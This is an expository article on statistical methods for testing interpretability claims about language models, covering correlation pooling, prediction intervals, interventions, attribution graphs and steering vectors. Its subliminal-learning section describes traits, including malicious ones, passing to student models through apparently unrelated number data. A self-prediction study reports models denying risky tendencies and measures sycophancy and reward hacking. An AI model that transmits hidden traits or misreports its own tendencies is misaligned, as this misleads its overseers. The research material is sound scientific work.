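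Even when the correlations really differ, finding out whether the mechanisms differ requires looking inside the network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing surface features, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. It searched for a circuit on each variant separately, then tested whether that circuit also reproduced the model's behaviour on other variants of the same task. Fewer than half of the 136 pairs passed, which suggests that what a person would call one task can involve several mechanisms. However, the circuits that failed to transfer still had a median overlap of 0.45 among their most important connections, compared with about 0.55 for the rest. Some of the failures may therefore reflect small differences between circuits rather than entirely separate ones.

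### Twenty reasoning traces

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) combines results from 20 reasoning traces, the texts that a model writes while working towards an answer. The researchers used two methods to measure how strongly each sentence in a trace affects each later one. The first blocked all attention to the earlier sentence and recorded how much the probabilities of the later sentence's tokens changed. The second replaced the earlier sentence with one of different meaning, let the model continue, and checked whether a sentence like the later one still appeared. Each method gave a matrix with one entry per pair of sentences, and the researchers wanted to know whether the two matrices agreed.

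Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, with more than 100,000 in total across the traces. Correlating all the entries at once would have treated every pair of sentences as independent evidence. Suppose 11 traces had a correlation of 0.2 and 9 had −0.2, with 5,000 entries each and the same means and spreads. The pooled correlation would be 0.02, with a z-score of 6.3. Changing one trace from 0.2 to −0.2 would reduce the z-score to 0, and changing two would make it −6.3, so such a result is very weak evidence about reasoning traces in general. In the real data, pooling would also have given the longest traces up to 40 times the weight of the shortest, and any trace with high average values in both matrices would have raised the correlation.

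The team therefore computed one Spearman correlation per trace and treated each trace as a single data point. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, or 18 according to Bogdan's other account of the analysis. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, at least 18 of the 20 traces would share a sign only 0.04 per cent of the time. The mean correlation was 0.20, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.27.

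That interval describes the mean, and single traces vary much more. With 20 traces, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 between traces, so the correlation in a new trace would probably fall between about −0.15 and 0.55. The methods agree on average, but not closely enough to rely on either one for a particular trace.

Consistent signs also don't rule out a confound present in every trace. Sentences close together tend to influence each other more, which could make any two measures of influence agree. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the attention-based scores with labels of which sentences logically build on which. The scores did better than random guessing, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest sentences. That study used different labels from the resampling matrix, so it doesn't explain the agreement that Bogdan and colleagues found. Their mean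 correlation was higher, at 0.34, among sentences fewer than five apart, where distance varies much less.

### Steering vectors across 36 datasets

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more likely. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) trained such vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each with its own dataset of two-choice questions. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour and the activations for the other answer. Braun then measured how much steering changed the logit difference between the two answers on 500 new questions.

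Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, and all of them moved the logit difference in the intended direction on average. But for about a third of all questions, it moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets, so on the worst datasets steering was no better than chance at moving the logit difference in the right direction.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would respond well to steering. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences used to compute it. Separability is the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, divided by their standard deviation. Both had significant Spearman correlations with the size of the effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Braun concludes that steering fails when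 a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. These correlations are more useful than an average effect because they let researchers guess in advance where steering will work. They come from one model and one collection of behaviours, so they need testing on others.

These predictors use one row per dataset, so they don't identify which questions inside a dataset will go wrong. Braun also found that vectors from different kinds of training prompt tended to succeed on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative.

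### Nine evaluations behind one mean

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. That rate is the output, and the model's prediction of it corresponds to the mechanism score. They computed a Pearson correlation for each model on each of nine evaluations and averaged the results.

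| Source of the prediction | Mean r | Lowest evaluation | Highest evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | −0.09 | 0.89 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the same questions | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.43 |

The behaviour of other models predicts reward hacking well (a correlation of 0.89) but hardly at all predicts the results of one of the two evaluations of conversational agents (−0.09), so the mean over datasets, 0.53, is a poor guide to either.

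Asking a model about itself and asking it about AI agents in general gave similar average correlations, with no significant difference. But on PropensityBench, a test of harmful tendencies, the correlation was 0.06 for questions about the model itself and 0.43 for questions about agents in general. Models answered the questions about themselves with near-constant denial, so their predictions barely distinguished riskier situations from safer ones. On the two agent evaluations, asking about the model itself did better (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), though these smaller gaps may be noise because each figure averages at most 12 models. The averages fit the paper's main conclusion that the answers are mostly generic, but the reasons for low accuracy seem to vary between evaluations.

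Blandfort and Pawar also guarded against some of the artefacts described above. For each model and evaluation, they estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates. They excluded cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank the situations, as it was for several of the newest models on agent tasks. The median ratio of correlation to ceiling was 0.69 for other models' behaviour and 0.27 for self-prediction with the exact questions. Noise in the outputs therefore doesn't explain why self-prediction was weak.

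### What to report, and when to average

The most informative report gives every dataset's coefficient with its interval, usually in a forest plot, which draws them one above another. The number of positive coefficients is a helpful summary when there are many datasets. It is not very informative with only four, and in the mixed set it would include a coefficient of 0.05 as a success. The report should also include τ and a prediction interval for the correlation on a new task.

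*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* warns that the confidence interval around an average doesn't describe the spread of the underlying effects, even though it often widens when they vary. It proposes a prediction interval, which on Fisher's scale is

f̄ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of f̄, and t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For the mixed set, SE² = 0.382/4 = 0.095 and t = 4.30. The interval runs from −0.98 to above 0.99 after conversion back to correlations, so four such different datasets reveal almost nothing about a fifth.

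With 20 datasets of the same average and spread, the prediction interval would run from −0.67 to 0.95, while the confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.23 to 0.65. A reader who saw only the confidence interval might expect a positive correlation on the next task. *Random effects meta‐analysis* recommends reporting both, with caution when there are few studies and a lot of heterogeneity. The prediction interval formula assumes that the new task resembles the ones already tested and that the true correlations are normally distributed around their average. The mixed set looks more like two groups, one near 0.8 and one near 0. If so, it is better to find out what distinguishes the groups.

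Averaging also has benefits. If the mechanism works equally well everywhere, averaging four datasets halves the standard error. Averaging over datasets chosen in advance also prevents researchers from reporting only the task where the mechanism did best. Explaining differences between tasks after seeing the results carries the same risk of selective reporting. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found no significant correlation between a feature of Claude 3.7's reasoning and its accuracy across all of GPQA, but found one among the hardest graduate-level questions. The average may have hidden a real pattern, but one significant result among several difficulty levels and many models could also be chance.

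Correlations within small datasets are often too noisy to trust. With ten points per dataset, the mixed set would have Q = 8.0 and p = 0.046, and with eight points, Q = 5.7 and p = 0.13. With so few points, the test can miss even large differences, so a non-significant Q doesn't show that the mechanism works equally well on every dataset.

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate estimates and a single average. A multilevel model, which estimates the datasets and their overall distribution together, moves each dataset's estimate towards the average, and moves noisy estimates furthest. In its simplest form, the new estimate is

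Wₖfₖ + (1 − Wₖ)f̄, with Wₖ = τ² / (τ² + 1/(nₖ − 3)).

With 100 points per dataset, W is 0.97 in the mixed set and the correlations hardly change. With ten points, τ² is 0.239 and W is 0.63, so a correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.70 and one of −0.10 becomes 0.13. The adjusted values are better estimates if the tasks' correlations vary around a common centre. If the mechanism is present on some tasks and absent on others, partial pooling makes the failures look like weak successes, so the report should show the original correlations beside the adjusted ones.

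## From correlation to cause: testing predicted effects of interventions

A mechanism score can pass every test described so far even if the model makes no use of the mechanism. Suppose an early feature in a network sends the same signal to two neurons, A and B. Later layers add twice A's activation to a logit difference, but nothing reads B. On four prompts, the network behaves like this:

| Prompt | Activation of A | Activation of B | Logit difference | With A set to 0 | With B set to 0 |
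|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A researcher who proposed B as the mechanism would find a perfect correlation with the logit difference, and testing more prompts would strengthen the case. Controlling for a confound such as word frequency wouldn't expose the error, because A and B respond identically to the text. If training created the shared signal, a comparison with untrained networks would also support B. The only evidence against B is in the last column, which shows that removing B has no effect.

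B is a by-product of the real cause. Other neurons correlate with an output because they encode a result that the model has already computed.

### Readable information and causal control

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) compared what researchers can read from a model's activations with what those activations control. It tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The system prompt told the model that it loved a certain number, and the user then asked for its favourite animal. The number unexpectedly affected how the model scored different animals.

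Velmurugan applied each model's output weights to the activations after each layer to find out how early the answer becomes readable. This gives a provisional score for each animal. The correlation between provisional and final scores rose similarly in both models, reaching half its final value about 72 per cent of the way through the smaller model and 74 per cent through the larger one.

To measure control, Velmurugan took pairs of prompts with different numbers, copied the activations at the answer position from one prompt (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the model finish its computation. A regression estimated how closely the final animal score followed the donor's usual score, holding the recipient's usual score constant. A slope of 1 would mean the final score followed the donor's completely. Halfway through the network, the slope was 0.04 in the smaller model and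 0.77 in the larger.

The larger model's answer therefore depended on these activations well before much of it could be decoded from them using the output weights. A weak correlation at that depth would have been a poor reason to dismiss them. Velmurugan cites an example of the opposite mismatch. In a 2026 study, Ma and Rui could read information about upcoming text from the activations of more than ten models, but changing the activations had little effect in all but one.

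Intervention results need shuffle tests too. Velmurugan's first analysis failed one because both quantities it compared included the recipient's score. Suppose, for example, that copying the activations resets the animal score to the same value whatever the donor. The measured change is that value minus the recipient's score, and the predicted change is the donor's score minus the recipient's. If the two prompts' scores are independent and equally variable, the predicted and measured changes have a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, even though the donor has no influence. The regression avoids this problem, and its slopes stayed near zero when Velmurugan reassigned the donors.

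### Predicting what happens when a feature is removed

An intervention makes the correlation test stronger because the researcher changes one internal value and keeps the prompt the same, so the prompt can't cause any difference between the runs with and without the change. The test then correlates the predicted effect of the change with its measured effect on the model's output, instead of correlating the mechanism score with the output itself.

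Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first trained a more interpretable substitute for a language model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The substitute consists of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. For each prompt, they added back the substitute's errors as fixed terms, so that its activations matched the real model's exactly. They also held constant the attention weights and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.

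With those quantities fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph maps these contributions. The edge from feature s to feature t equals the activation of s times the weight connecting s to t.

Features also affect each other indirectly, so the team calculated an influence score that covers every path between two features:

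1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide the edges entering each feature by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The results form a matrix A.
3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

A contains the direct links, A² contains the two-step paths, and so on. Suppose feature t gets 20 per cent of its input from s and 50 per cent from m, and m gets 60 per cent of its input from s. The influence of s on t is then 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50.

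To test these scores, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature from the real model in turn and recorded how much every later feature changed, as a fraction of its original activation. They applied each removal over three layers, starting at the feature's own layer, and let the rest of the model respond. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and the absolute size of the change was 0.72.

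That is good evidence that the graphs describe something real, but part of the agreement comes from the design. The graph and the experiment use the same fixed attention weights, so the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match. Ameisen and colleagues make this point, and say the real test is whether indirect effects occur as predicted, as when one feature affects another only through a third. The figure of 0.72 combines direct and indirect effects, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict the indirect ones. It also leaves out any effect that removing a feature would have on where the model attends.

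The team compared each feature's influence on the final output, over all paths, with two simpler scores: its direct edge to the output and its activation. They removed each feature and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved. They then took logarithms and calculated the Pearson correlation between the divergence and each score. Influence predicted the effects best and activation worst. This comparison is more informative than a shuffle because strongly active features tend to have larger effects whether or not the graph is right.

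### Where the predictions go wrong

In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and in the real model, then compared the resulting changes in later activations. One layer on, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its size. The predicted changes at this layer were therefore about the right size, and nearly all of the error was in their direction.

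The errors then compounded from layer to layer. The predicted direction got gradually worse, while the predicted size could become very wrong. The team suspects this error in size arises because the real model rescales its activations and the substitute doesn't.

The case studies also had trouble with effect sizes. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Some detailed predictions were only partly right. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

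### What the two coefficients leave out

Since r and ρ ignore the scale and the average level of the predictions, a test of predicted effects also needs measures that don't. Suppose a mechanism predicts how much a logit difference will drop when a researcher removes each of five features, and three invented models respond as follows:

| Feature removed | Predicted drop | Drop in model 1 | Drop in model 2 | Drop in model 3 |
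|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| r and ρ | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Regression slope | | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 0.63 | 2.99 | 3.07 |
| Same error if one predicts no effect | | 3.32 | 0.33 | 1.41 |

The mechanism predicts the effects of removals well in model 1. In model 2 the effects are a tenth as large as in model 1, and in model 3 two removals have the opposite effect to the one predicted. A prediction of no effect would have been more accurate for both model 2 and model 3.

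The regression slope of measured on predicted effects is r × s(y)/s(x), where s(x) and s(y) are the standard deviations of the predicted and measured effects. It exposes the problem in model 2 but misses the one in model 3, where every drop is 3 units lower than in model 1. The mean squared error catches both:

mean squared error = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (s(x) − r × s(y))² + (1 − r²) × s(y)².

The standard deviations here are calculated with a divisor of n. The first term is the error in the average effect, the second is the error in the spread, and the third is scatter that shifting or rescaling the predictions could not remove. The terms are 7.29, 1.66 and 0.004 for model 2, and 9.00, 0.02 and 0.38 for model 3. The correlation is high because scatter is small compared with the variance of the measured effects, but most of the error comes from the other two terms.

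Calculating this error requires signed predictions in the same units as the output. The influence scores in an attribution graph can't be used, because step 1 removes their signs and step 2 removes their units. A correlation of 0.72 therefore doesn't show whether removing one feature raises or lowers another feature's activation.

A mechanism can also predict effects accurately but account for little of the behaviour. In the earlier experiment with expert cues, erasing the fitted direction had a detectable effect, but it was only 0.28 per cent as large as the effect of changing the cue. Reporting such a percentage prevents readers from mistaking a detectable effect for an important one.

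Ameisen and colleagues calculate two scores for each graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to the most important features. For one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. An older design, in which each feature writes to only one layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. The two designs therefore scored almost the same on completeness, although the older one had far fewer complete paths.

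### The dispute over subliminal learning

Research on subliminal learning contains both kinds of evidence, and they don't always favour the same mechanism. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered that a language model can acquire a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In their best-known example, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. They found the effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

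Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that certain tokens are entangled. Because a language model has many more tokens than dimensions to represent them in, raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087", and vice versa. A teacher model with a preference for owls would then output "087" more often, and a student model that learned to output "087" would become more likely to output "owl".

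Part of the evidence is correlational. For most animals, the numbers linked to the animal were more common in its training data than in the data for other animals. Naming an animal's linked number in a prompt also tended to work for the same animals as subliminal learning. Both methods worked for cats and penguins, for example, but not for dogs or lions. But both results could depend on something else, such as how strongly the model represents each animal.

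They also tried two interventions. Telling Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1 to 90 per cent. This shows that the number can affect the preference through the prompt, but not that students learn it the same way. In the other, they excluded tokens with a probability below 5 per cent when generating the owl data, and the success rate of subliminal learning in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60 to about 28 per cent. This filter changes the training data, as a test of the hypothesis should, but it removes every improbable token, whether or not it is linked to owls.

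*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi and colleagues, used more specific interventions and concluded that the effect doesn't need entangled tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the effect persisted when students trained only on tokens that weren't entangled. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would write different tokens. Excluding these positions from the training objective removed most of the effect.

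*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on the divergence tokens alone preserves the effect. It also measured how much the log-probability of each token in the teacher's output differed between biased and neutral prompts. The five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67 per cent of the total in the owl data and 71 per cent in data from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses. This correlational evidence is consistent with a few positions carrying the signal, but only the training experiments show that students learn from those positions.

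Entanglement has a causal role in some settings. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, but excluded the preferred token from the training objective. The preference still transferred, but it stopped transferring when Madl edited that token's output weights to remove their overlap with those of similar tokens. Random edits of the same size had no effect. The same edit stopped a preference for a digit from transferring through number sequences, but the preference was already weak in that setting, and Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main cause there.

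Madl also found that, within one family of models, transfer correlated with how closely the student's first training update pointed in the direction the teacher had moved when it learned the trait. When Madl intervened by using a separately trained student, this alignment fell from 0.29 to 0.07 but the trait transferred just as well, which showed that transfer did not depend on the alignment.

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector from the data, which they calculate as the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the prompt that gives it the trait. For each of 16 animals in Qwen, they added the animal's vector directly to the model's activations and measured the share of answers that named the animal. Across the animals, this share correlated at 0.75 with the share after subliminal learning. The four animals that the model never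 named with the vector added didn't transfer through subliminal learning either. Peacocks were an exception, since their vector worked well but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two.

The interventions support the same explanation. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Adding the vector to a model with no special prompt made it produce numbers that transferred the trait. In the trained student, restoring the original model's activations along the learned direction removed more than half of the behaviour, so a single direction explains much of the effect but possibly not all. This account is compatible with divergence tokens, which show where the signal is in the data but not what the student does with it.

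All of these results may depend on how researchers train the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappears when they train all of a model's parameters. It appears with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead, and is strongest when those matrices are of intermediate size. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt. A mechanism established in one of these settings may therefore not operate in another.

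### Agreement between models

Researchers often study a model they can open in order to explain one they can't. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well this works on 11 language models. Their main data were 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. The prediction was the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. To measure an attribution, they deleted one sentence and recorded the change in this difference. They compared pairs of models using r², the square of the Pearson correlation:

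| Compared between two models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Size of the change in activations after a deletion | 0.843 |
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Attributions | 0.451 |
| Direction of the change in activations, relative to the answer | 0.201 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 |

The rows on attention between models and on activations cover only the models with accessible internals. Those models attend to much the same sentences, and removing a sentence changes their activations by similar amounts. But the changes often shift the answer in different directions, so the attributions agree much less.

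Attention's poor result is partly due to the measure. Deleting a sentence can push the answer towards yes or no, but attention weights are never negative. If both directions were equally common, attention could track the size of each effect perfectly and still have a correlation of zero with the signed effects. Chlenski and colleagues compared the size of the change in activations with the absolute attributions. This did better, but the median r² was still only 0.108. Agreement between models on an internal signal is therefore weak evidence that the signal explains their answers.

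Much of the agreement on predictions comes from models separating questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, which complicates the comparison with attributions. Among questions with the answer yes, the median r² was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among questions with the answer no, it was 0.407 and 0.429. The models still disagree about which sentences matter, but once the correct answer is held constant, they don't agree much more about how confident to be.

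### Why interventions can mislead

Removing a component can have no effect even though the model uses it. Suppose two attention heads each add 4 to a logit difference, but a later layer caps the total at 4. Removing either head leaves the logit difference at 4, and removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Components that were inactive before a removal can also compensate for it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore caution that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary.

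The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the original activation. Suppose a feature adds its activation to a logit, and its activation is 6 on this prompt and 5 on average. Setting it to zero lowers the logit by 6, setting it to its average lowers the logit by 1, and inserting its value of 9 from another prompt raises the logit by 3. Using the average removes only what is specific to this prompt, while using zero also removes the feature's average contribution. A value far outside the feature's normal range might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, which is why Blank and colleagues avoided zeroing the student's steering direction.

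Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable such effects are. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each connection between components on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

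Variation of this size is manageable when researchers need only an average. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. Variation is a greater problem when researchers use the estimates to decide which connections belong to a circuit, because small changes can move a connection across the threshold. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated the search, pairs of the resulting circuits shared on average 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either circuit.

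Changing the method could make a bigger difference. For a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year, one version of the search found 28 connections and another found 10. The versions differed in how they combined effects across prompts and in what they replaced the original activations with. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet each matched the full model's answer on about 80 per cent of prompts. We therefore can't conclude that either circuit is the one the model uses just because it reproduces the model's behaviour.

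Researchers can search for a strong intervention just as they can search for a strong correlation. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for testing whether a feature can affect the output, but it exaggerates the typical effect. A fair comparison with a random feature would try the same ranges for that feature and also use the one with the largest effect.

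A large effect from an intervention may not be specific to the proposed mechanism. Removing a component that keeps activations at the right scale could disrupt almost any answer, even if the component's activation is unrelated to which answer the model prefers. A correlation across prompts helps test whether that activation varies with the behaviour the component is supposed to explain.

If a component correlates with the output but removing it has no effect, the researcher can try removing it together with a suspected backup. In the example with two attention heads, the logit difference would fall to 0 only when both are removed. In the example from the start of this section, by contrast, removing neuron B would change nothing even after neuron A had been removed.
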